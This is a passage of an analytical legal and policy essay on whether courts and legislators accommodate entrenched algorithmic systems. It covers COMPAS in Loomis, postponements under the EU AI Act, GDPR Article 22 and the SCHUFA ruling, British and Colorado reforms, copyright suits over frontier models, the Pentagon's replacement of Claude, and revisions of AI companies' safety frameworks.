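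Defenders of the tools can reply that judges' unaided decisions are no more transparent. Pruss describes an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn (2016), who gave US federal judges fictitious cases in which the precedents were strong or weak and the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic. The defendant's personal characteristics predicted the rulings better than the precedents did, yet the judges mentioned only the law in their written reasons. An algorithm at least gives the same score to the same data, and researchers can test it on thousands of past cases, as they did in Broward County.

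This is a good argument against banning risk scores and changing nothing else. But it also casts doubt on the safeguards in *Loomis*, which require judges to explain which factors besides the score support the sentence. If written reasons do not reveal why a judge chose a sentence, an appeals court cannot use them to tell whether a score was decisive. The tools also do not replace human judgment in practice. In Kentucky, judges' biases apparently affected which scores they accepted.

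### Whether *Loomis* was an accommodation

*Loomis* clearly meets the first two conditions. The rights to accurate information and an individualized sentence existed before COMPAS, and its secret formula, based on group data, made both harder to uphold.

The third condition is only partly met. Under the judges' narrow reading of the right to check a presentence report, a defendant who can see the inputs and the result need not see how one produced the other. The vendor, equivant, welcomed the outcome, and its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* emphasised that the state could continue to use COMPAS. But the ruling also imposed new limits on Wisconsin judges. A year earlier, a state appeals court had approved the use of COMPAS at sentencing without considering due process.

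There is little evidence on the fourth condition. The justices considered Loomis's arguments in the context of a national movement toward risk assessment. Legislatures in several states, including Kentucky, Ohio and Pennsylvania, had required risk assessments in sentencing, and others allowed them. The judges in *Malenchik* had also noted the growing acceptance of such tools. But neither court said that ending the use of the scores would be disruptive. If Loomis had won, other people sentenced with COMPAS reports might have asked for new hearings, but the Wisconsin opinion does not mention this possibility.

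COMPAS was also much easier to remove than MERS. A judge could have set the assessment aside and passed sentence the same afternoon, which is roughly what Horne said he could have done. The court was probably influenced mainly by its own commitment to the policy. One of its committees had set up a group in 2004 to study how to improve public safety and reduce imprisonment, and the court's opinion describes Wisconsin as a leader in evidence-based practice. The justices would probably have allowed a new tool of the same kind, reasoning that more information leads to better sentences. Indiana's judges reasoned this way in 2010 about the LSI-R, which several of the state's local probation departments had only recently adopted.

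Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS for the whole state in 2012, and four years later nobody had completed a study of how well it worked there. If no court had yet used the scores, the justices could have required a study first without disrupting anything, and they might have done so. Instead they let sentencing continue and required a warning about the missing study. This part of the ruling most resembles accommodation. In Canada, by contrast, long use counted against the prison service, because it had known of the concerns since 2000 and had plenty of time to investigate them.

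## Rules on automated decisions in the EU, Britain and Colorado

Since 2025 Britain and Colorado have relaxed their general rules on automated decision-making, the use of software to make, or largely determine, a decision about a person. The EU has postponed some of its rules and considered relaxing another. Over the same period, employers, lenders and public bodies were adopting more of the software. The timing alone is weak evidence that legislators were accommodating systems already in use, because many of the duties had not yet applied to anyone. An article of the EU's AI Act that exempts many systems already on the market is better evidence.

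### The AI Act's high-risk duties and their new dates

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in hiring, education, migration control and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device. The company that provides a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data for bias, document its design, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and ensure suitable accuracy and security. It must also show that the system meets these requirements before selling it.

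Companies can most easily show that a system complies with the EU's AI Act by following harmonised standards, which are technical specifications written by Europe's standards bodies. Regulators presume that a system built to these standards complies. Without them, a company selling a credit-scoring program has to decide for itself how accurate the program must be, and a regulator may later disagree.

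The standards were late, and in November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed postponing the high-risk duties in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) (an omnibus is a single law that amends several others). The final version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems were due to start.

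| | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products begin | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Stand-alone systems are exempt if first sold or used before | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Existing systems meant for public authorities must comply by | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |
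| Generative systems already on sale must mark their output from | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Employers must ensure a sufficient level | Employers must take measures to support it |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

The official reasons for the new dates are that the standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act and the bodies that would check systems. According to the regulation, keeping the original date would have risked "a significant increase in implementation costs".

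Missing standards and other compliance tools had caused the delay, so the Commission proposed that the duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that these were available. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, preferred fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duties will therefore begin in December 2027, regardless of when the standards are ready.

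### The exemption for systems already on the market

The original AI Act already exempted many existing systems. Article 111 applies the Act to high-risk systems that were on the market before the cut-off date only if their designs change significantly after it. The 2026 amendment moved the cut-off date to match the new start date for the duties. Under an accompanying recital, the relevant date is when a company first sold or used that type and model. The company may then sell further copies "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged".

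If a company sells its first copy of a program for screening job applications in November 2027 and a competitor launches an identical program in January 2028, the competitor must comply with the high-risk duties, but the first company can still sell new copies in 2030 without complying. Under the original dates, both would have had to comply. The postponement therefore gave companies 16 more months to prepare and also created a lasting exemption for any stand-alone system that first goes on sale during those months, unless the provider redesigns it or intends it for public authorities.

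This exemption is an accommodation written into the law before most of the law applies. A system qualifies because it is already in use, whether or not it is safe. The exemption resembles the cut-off date in *Eaton* but reaches further, because the Massachusetts judges protected completed sales, whereas an exempt hiring program can keep making decisions about new people for years.

Legislators commonly exempt existing products when they tighten a safety rule. A car built before a new emissions standard usually stays legal, because recalling every old car would cost too much and a company may be unable to reconstruct design records it was never asked to keep. The comparison works less well for software, because a program doesn't wear out like a car and can be copied indefinitely.

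The exemption does not cover practices that the Act bans, and data protection and discrimination law still apply to exempt systems. Public authorities, such as those that ran SyRI in the Netherlands, must bring their systems into line with the Act by August 2030. Most software changes often, so if regulators treat retraining a model as a significant change in design, few exemptions will last long. Otherwise, companies will have a reason to keep an old design even when they could improve it.

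Providers of generative AI got a much smaller concession. The Act requires them to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that software can recognise them. Providers with systems already on the market got four extra months to comply, so that they could adapt "without disrupting the market", according to the regulation. Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission had proposed six months and Parliament three. Of the reasons in the regulation, this one comes closest to the fourth condition for accommodation, because it cites the effect on systems already in use. But the extra time ran out on 2 December 2026, and the duty itself did not change.

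Wide use also led the EU to make one rule stricter. The regulation cites the "widespread use" of AI that creates non-consensual sexual images as a reason for banning it. It also bans AI that generates child sexual abuse material. The Council and Parliament added these bans to the Commission's proposal in March 2026. They cover systems intended to produce such images, as well as general image generators that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. They apply regardless of when a system went on sale. Banning "nudification" apps disrupts little because banks and public agencies do not depend on them, and providers of general image generators can comply by adding safeguards.

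### The GDPR's rule and the SCHUFA ruling

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's GDPR has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still demand human review and contest the decision.

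The word "solely" left an obvious way around the rule. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. An applicant who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

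The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, because the lender did not know the formula and the agency would say it had made no decision. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person never objects.

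As in *Loomis*, a human made the final decision. The Wisconsin judges thought this largely solved the problem, but the European judges asked how much the score had influenced the decision, and took the stricter view even though German lenders routinely used credit scores. The ruling did not end credit scoring. The exceptions remained available, and the judges left a German court to decide whether national law validly authorised the scores.

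### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On the same day as its AI proposal, the Commission published another omnibus, which would amend the GDPR. Its official purpose, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework (Digital Omnibus)* (2025), was to make the EU more competitive and reduce the regulatory burden while maintaining high standards.

The proposal would have recast Article 22 as a list of the circumstances in which software may decide alone. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a conditional permission. The exceptions would have stayed much the same, but the one for contracts would have become easier to use. On a strict reading of "necessary", a lender whose software immediately approves or refuses small online loans cannot use the contract exception if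 an employee could have made the same decision. Under the proposal, that possibility would no longer rule out the exception.

The proposal kept the broad reading of "decision" from the SCHUFA case but would have reduced its effect, because more of the decisions the court had brought under Article 22 could have qualified for the contract exception.

The EU's data protection authorities thought the changes needed clarification to be "meaningful and legally sound", according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*. The Council's first draft then dropped the new structure, a change EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft, explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), also kept the prohibition, but its recital on contracts adopted the Commission's main practical point that a decision can be necessary for a contract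 even if it could be made without software. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, so the lender in the example would still have gained a good argument.

The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states' governments had settled their position on the whole package on 21 October 2026. They could not start negotiating a final text until Parliament had agreed its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling remain the law until the governments and Parliament agree.

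### Britain's move from prohibition to permission

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles, the kind of change that the Council resisted.

| | Article 22 | British law since 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Software may not make significant decisions alone | Software may make them if safeguards are in place |
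| When software may decide alone | For a contract, under a law, or with explicit consent | In general, if the use of the data is otherwise lawful |
| Sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity | Tighter limits | Tighter limits remain |
| Safeguards | Human review, and a chance to comment and to contest | The same, plus information about the decision |
| Meaning of "solely" automated | Not defined | "no meaningful human involvement" |

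The new definition should stop companies from avoiding the safeguards by having an employee approve every result without looking at it. It may still cover fewer decisions than the SCHUFA ruling does. If a loan officer seriously considers each application but relies heavily on a credit score, a British court could find the officer's involvement meaningful, whereas in the EU the score itself could count as the decision. The SCHUFA ruling came after Brexit and does not bind British courts.

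The government planned to bring the change into force in December 2025 but postponed it until February 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026). Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that the new rules apply only from that date. They therefore do not help a company that broke Article 22 in 2024, whereas Australia's parliament validated officials' past decisions. The data protection regulator began consulting on new guidance on 31 March 2026.

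Law firms say the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is meant to promote innovation. *Key Provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, by the employment law firm Littler, suggests that employers consider whether to expand their use of automated decisions in human resources. This advice would make little sense if the Act had only legalised what companies were already doing. The change looks designed mainly for future use, though some companies were probably breaking Article 22 or testing its limits.

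Personal data can flow freely from the EU to Britain only while the Commission considers British protection adequate. According to Mondaq's *UK data protection and privacy reform goes live*, the Commission examined the rules on automated decisions, among others, when it reviewed that status, and the British government did not pursue a more sweeping overhaul because it wanted to keep the status. Even so, Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* calls the change to these rules and a related one on reusing data the most material divergence from the EU's GDPR since Brexit.

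Supporters of the British version can argue that an applicant who gets an explanation and a human review may not care whether the law calls the original decision permitted or prohibited, and that other applicants get a faster answer. But these safeguards mostly help people who notice that something went wrong and ask for a review. Many of the people accused through MiDAS in Michigan would have struggled to do either. A prohibition instead requires the company to find an exception before it uses the software.

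### Colorado's law that never took effect

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI. It required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment caused by the software. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before its effective date of February 2026.

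Colorado legislators could not agree on amendments to the state's 2024 AI law in their regular session in 2025. In a special session later that year, they moved its effective date to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the law in federal court, and Attorney General Phillip Weiser confirmed that the state would not enforce it that summer while a replacement was pending, Lowenstein Sandler reported. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, so the 2024 law will never take effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026).

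| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk AI systems | Automated tools that materially influence consequential decisions |
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Rights for the people affected | Notice, correction and appeal | Transparency and other consumer rights |
| Takes effect | February 2026, then 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

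Consequential decisions cover matters such as jobs, housing, health care and education. The replacement law still applies to a wide range of businesses, and although it drops the duty of care, other statutes forbid discrimination. But an impact assessment could have revealed a biased tool before it harmed anyone. With notice and appeal, the company may learn of the bias only after a rejected applicant complains, and one applicant can rarely see a pattern that affects thousands. EPIC criticised the replacement for removing many important safety and testing requirements.

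Supporters of the replacement saw the original law as overregulation. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says that such concerns led to a bipartisan committee, whose report recommended the changes. Its examples of those concerns are the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's agreement to delay the AI Act. The EU reached that agreement in May 2026, the month Polis signed the replacement, so it came too late to have prompted the committee, but the Commission's November 2025 proposal could have influenced the committee. The bill had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

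Colorado's replacement for its AI Act will apply to consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Because the law goes by the date of the decision, a hiring program that an employer bought in 2020 gets no exemption for its age. The EU's duties depend instead on the date of the system.

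### How much entrenchment explains

The lack of technical standards is a good explanation for postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties. The standards would have been just as late if no bank or employer had used AI, although the number of companies affected made it harder to go ahead without them. But the lack of standards does not explain why the EU extended the exemption to systems sold during the delay. Legislators could have postponed the duties until December 2027 and still required those systems to comply from then on. A lack of standards in 2026 is no reason to exempt a system in 2030. The changes in Britain and Colorado had nothing to do with standards.

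Industry pressure is easier to document than to measure. Banks, many of which use AI to assess borrowers, welcomed the delay to the AI Act (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). In June 2026 more than 30 trade associations jointly called on the Council to postpone its decision on the GDPR omnibus, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by AAVIT, a Czech association that took part. The Council did so, but eight governments led by Germany had also asked for more time, possibly for their own reasons. Colorado's businesses objected before they had to comply, so they were reacting to expected costs.

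Governments also worried about competitiveness, and in the EU they said so openly. White reported that when the Council agreed its position on the GDPR, the Irish minister Thomas Byrne said the changes would reduce compliance costs and "boost competitiveness and innovation". This motive is distinct from entrenchment because it concerns systems that companies might build or buy in future. It can also be a reason for stricter rules, as when Britain held back on loosening its rules to protect its access to European data.

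Some of the original rules were hard to defend as written. According to the amending regulation, the AI Act's definition of a safety component was unclear and risked classing too many systems as high-risk. Colorado's governor had doubts about the 2024 law on the day he signed it. Like the drafting accident in Australian child support law, these were reasons for change unrelated to entrenchment.

Critics of the EU's approach disagree about what was wrong with it. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, accused the Commission of weakening protections "under the guise" of technical simplification, and without an impact assessment. The complaint about the assessment is serious, because one could have estimated how many systems the longer exemption would cover. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of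 high-risk systems and that the omnibus only postponed the problem. The European Law Institute's *Proposed Revisions to the Digital Omnibus* supports simplification as timely but proposes extensive redrafting. Raposo is right that most of the high-risk duties survived, but for a system first sold before December 2027 the change may be permanent.

These changes mostly fail the second condition of the test for accommodation. No system could break the AI Act's high-risk duties or Colorado's 2024 law before they applied. Article 22 was already in force, and some automated decisions were hard to reconcile with it, but the known reasons for relaxing it have more to do with growth and simplicity than with the cost of removing software. The main exception is the exemption in Article 111, because a system must already be in use to benefit from it.

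Postponement may also entrench systems that were not entrenched at the start. By December 2027, more employers and lenders will have built their operations around systems that the AI Act exempts. If the EU later tried to end the exemption, these businesses could truthfully say that replacing the systems would be expensive.

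## Rules for frontier AI models already in wide use

The AI Act's postponed duties apply to software used for a particular task, such as screening applicants or scoring borrowers. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can do those tasks and many others, so a court or regulator taking one off the market would disrupt them all. Copyright law, an attempted government ban and the AI companies' own safety promises have each tested whether a rule can constrain such a model.

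### Use and dependence

More than a billion people now use AI. Companies also give longer tasks to agents, AI models that work through many steps with little supervision. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, estimated that when its researchers gave agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Researchers at an AI company are unusual users, though, and they choose which tasks to hand over.

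Government use has grown too. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration, which buys technology for American federal agencies, arranged for them to get Anthropic's model Claude for $1 per user. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a defence official who had told staff not to bring in any work they hadn't run through AI at least once.

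A model can be widely used without its users depending on it. One person can switch chatbots in a few minutes, but an organisation takes much longer if it has connected a model to its files, trained staff to use it and cleared it to handle secret material.

### Copyright and fair use

Developers train frontier models on enormous quantities of text, much of it under copyright, and they have to copy the text to do so. Copying a protected work normally requires permission. American law makes an exception for fair use, which judges decide case by case by weighing four factors:

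- the purpose of the copying, including whether it is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original;
- the nature of the work, since a novel gets more protection than a list of facts;
- how much of the work the copier took;
- the effect on the market for the work.

These factors are flexible enough for a judge to approve a new technology without changing the rule, so a victory for an AI company does not necessarily mean the law has changed to accommodate it.

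Two federal judges in California applied the fair use factors to AI training in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training Claude on three authors' books was highly transformative. He compared the authors' fear of competition from the model's output to complaining that schools teach children to write. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. But he held that downloading more than seven million pirated copies and keeping them as a permanent library was not fair use.

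Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but he thought that training without permission would often be illegal. He reasoned that a model can produce endless competing books, which may shrink the market for the originals. The thirteen authors in the case lost because they had offered almost no evidence of this harm, and the ruling bound only them.

In response to the argument that the technology was too important to obstruct, Chhabria called the idea that adverse copyright rulings would stop it "ridiculous". If the companies needed the books as badly as they claimed, he reasoned, they would find a way to pay for them. The Massachusetts judges in *Eaton* had taken warnings about disruption much more seriously, but their ruling could undo house sales, whereas Chhabria was considering a bill that a rich company could pay.

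Alsup's ruling on the pirated library left Anthropic facing a trial on damages, which the Copyright Act sets at between $750 and $150,000 per work, with the highest amounts reserved for wilful infringement. The settlement covered about 480,000 works, so a jury could have awarded anything from $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work, and agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to withdraw or retrain Claude. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

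ROSS Intelligence trained a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a rival research service. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this was not fair use, the Rio Times reported. The judges distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the ruling leaves open whether training generative AI on copyrighted material is fair use. ROSS had closed in 2021, so ruling against it could not disrupt anyone's work.

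Authors and news publishers are still suing OpenAI and Microsoft, according to the Authors Alliance, a writers' group that follows the litigation. These suits could threaten models in daily use. In its 2023 complaint, the New York Times asked the court to order models trained on its articles destroyed. The Copyright Act lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies, but a judge would first have to decide whether a trained model counts as a copy.

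None of these American rulings ordered a company to withdraw or retrain a deployed model. A German court came closer in November 2025, when judges in Munich held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs and that this counted as copying. They ordered the company to stop, but the order concerned the lyrics and did not require OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline. The company could appeal.

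Regulators have made companies delete models that were less widely used than frontier models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. The order shows that deletion is a practical remedy, but not whether a judge would require it for a model with hundreds of millions of users.

Copyright therefore does not yet meet the fourth condition for accommodation. Alsup and Chhabria based their rulings on the purpose of the copying and the evidence of harm, and neither relied on the number of users or the cost of retraining. Those considerations are more likely to matter when a court chooses a remedy. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), an American judge must weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest before permanently banning a product. If the New York Times wins, OpenAI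 could argue that too many people depend on its models for the court to order them destroyed, and the judge could award money instead.

### The attempt to remove Claude from the US government

In February 2026 the US government tried to stop using Anthropic's models altogether. It was not enforcing a law that Claude had broken, so the test for accommodation does not apply. But the attempt is the best available evidence of how easily an embedded frontier model can be replaced.

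American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was for a time the only AI model authorised in classified settings. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described a "whoa moment" when its leaders realised how dependent they might be on one supplier.

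Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop those two limits. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The supply chain risk label is for suppliers that might enable an adversary to sabotage military systems. Invoking the act would have treated Claude as essential to national security.

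Anthropic did not agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. In a memo of 5 March, the Pentagon told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September.

| Part of the government | What happened | Time after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude | Same day |
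| Treasury | Made Anthropic's models unavailable | About a week |
| Pentagon's classified systems | Moved about 90% of the work to other models | Just over six months |
| Pentagon as a whole | Reportedly stopped using Anthropic's products | Just over seven months |

Civilian agencies could act quickly partly because they could block a chatbot and work out the consequences later. Three days after the order, the health department told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Companies that sold software to the government had a harder time. Their trade associations reported terminated contracts and disrupted work, though one Anthropic partner switched to a competing model to serve the Food and Drug Administration.

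The civilian ban was also too short to show how much harm it would have done. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's orders against Anthropic while the company's lawsuit continued. PBS reported that the administration then removed the labels and took other steps that allowed employees and contractors to keep using Claude.

#### Replacing Claude in the military

The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the president's order. Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir that analyses classified data and helps the military choose and rank targets. Sources told the Washington Post that the military would keep using Claude until a replacement was phased in, according to McNamee. CBS News also reported its use in the war, according to *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026). But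 a Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, according to *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton).

To replace Claude, staff had to disconnect it from each system separately, and any substitute needed security approval before it could handle classified material, Scientific American reported. One specialist told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". Models also make different mistakes, so people who had learned Claude's had to learn another model's. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated that recertifying replacements for classified networks could take 12 to 18 months, according to Circlo.

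The Pentagon apparently moved faster than that. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters on 10 September that it had transferred about 90% of its classified work and had moved Maven "months ago". *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) cites a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had missed its end-of-August target because so many systems contained Claude. Michael had an interest in presenting the change as a success, and nobody has published an independent account of how well the replacements work.

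AI models are in some ways easier to replace than an old database. A deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software, so customers upgrade by replacing the whole model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already had a procedure for this and tested each new version before approving it, but they had only ever replaced one Claude model with another.

The Pentagon also had alternatives to Claude and brought in models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Michael said that Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster. He said relying on a single model was a mistake even apart from the dispute.

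Replacing a model can disrupt work even when a substitute exists. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could do the work of four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the government platform, which did not let users build agents or connect a model to their email, so a better model on the same platform might not have saved much time. Circlo also reported that some staff had gone back to analysing data by hand in Excel, but it did not say how many.

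#### The lawsuits over the ban

Anthropic challenged the ban in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws. In California, Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused in April to suspend the other designation, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). MeriTalk reported that Anthropic was then shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies.

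The D.C. Circuit judges did consider how much the military needed AI, but they treated this as a reason to let the Pentagon choose its own supplier. They did not want courts managing "how, and through whom" it obtained "vital AI technology" during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing some national security tasks, as Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. It will probably agree to, in the view of Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

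Lin had to consider disruption more directly. When an American agency acts unlawfully, a judge can cancel the action or leave it in force while the agency corrects it. The choice depends on how serious the errors are and how much disruption cancelling would cause. An appeals court had once left an unlawful decision in place because cancelling it could have caused blackouts. The government asked Lin to leave the designation in force, but she found no evidence that cancelling it would do harm. Her earlier order had blocked the ban for five months, and the government could not identify any resulting damage.

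This rule lets American judges openly consider how disruptive it would be to undo a government decision. A future government could use it to defend an unlawful approval of a frontier model by arguing that too many agencies rely on the model for a judge to cancel the approval. In Anthropic's case, however, the government wanted to preserve the ban.

The AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argued that a company should not both become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Concern about depending on a supplier is reasonable, whatever one thinks of the two limits. It is also a reason to have several suppliers, which the Pentagon could have arranged without calling Anthropic a security risk.

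The government did not consistently avoid Anthropic. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model with strong hacking abilities. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. In September, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, the General Services Administration extended its $1 offer to other agencies until 31 October.

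The Pentagon's experience suggests that a determined customer can replace one company's model in well under a year if rivals sell something similar. The Pentagon replaced Claude with other frontier models, however, so its experience does not show that it could do without them altogether. A rule that only one company breaks is therefore easier to enforce than one that they all break. If a court found that every major developer had trained its models illegally, customers would have no lawful substitute.

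### Revisions of company safety frameworks

AI companies have also written rules for themselves, called safety frameworks. Each framework lists the dangerous abilities the developer will test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the protections it will put in place before training or releasing a model that has them. The developer can rewrite the framework without asking a court or legislature.

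| Framework | Main promise or change |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Would pause training or delay release if its safety measures fell behind its models |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Would not release a model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard for riskier models no longer has to stop some employees with access to them |
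| Anthropic, February 2026 | No longer promises to pause regardless of what rivals do; will publish safety goals and regular risk reports |

OpenAI attached conditions to its clause about rivals. It said that before adjusting its requirements, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are useful, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments, because the new framework also narrowed an earlier promise to test modified versions of its models.

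Anthropic's May 2025 revision of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was criticized for its timing. The company narrowed the security standard about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected that the revised standard no longer required protection against many of the employees best placed to steal the model. This change looks the most like fitting a rule to a product, though the model was not yet in use, so nobody depended on it.

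The February 2026 revision went further and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that governments had been slow to act and that tests often could not show clearly whether a model was dangerous.

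Chris Painter of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models. He told *Time* magazine that he welcomed the emphasis on publishing more, but feared that without fixed thresholds danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. His objection is strong. The original promise was valuable because it committed Anthropic before the company knew how expensive a pause would be, and a risk report does not commit it to stop.

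Competition explains these changes better than deployment does. OpenAI's clause depends on what a rival releases, and Anthropic's argument would apply equally to a company with no customers. Neither company said it had to relax its rules because people relied on its existing models. Deployment may still have contributed indirectly, since a company that earns billions from its models loses more by falling behind. Politics is a less convincing explanation, even though Anthropic published its 2026 policy on the day Hegseth gave it his ultimatum. The policy and the Pentagon's demands concerned different restrictions, and Anthropic kept the two that Hegseth wanted removed.

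A law can make developers' safety promises somewhat harder to abandon. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state could punish a developer for violating its framework, but the developer could still change the framework, even to weaken it, if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### The White House Accord

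On 29 September 2026 President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. The signing came four days after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Even so, Anthropic and five other companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to deadlines under the accord.

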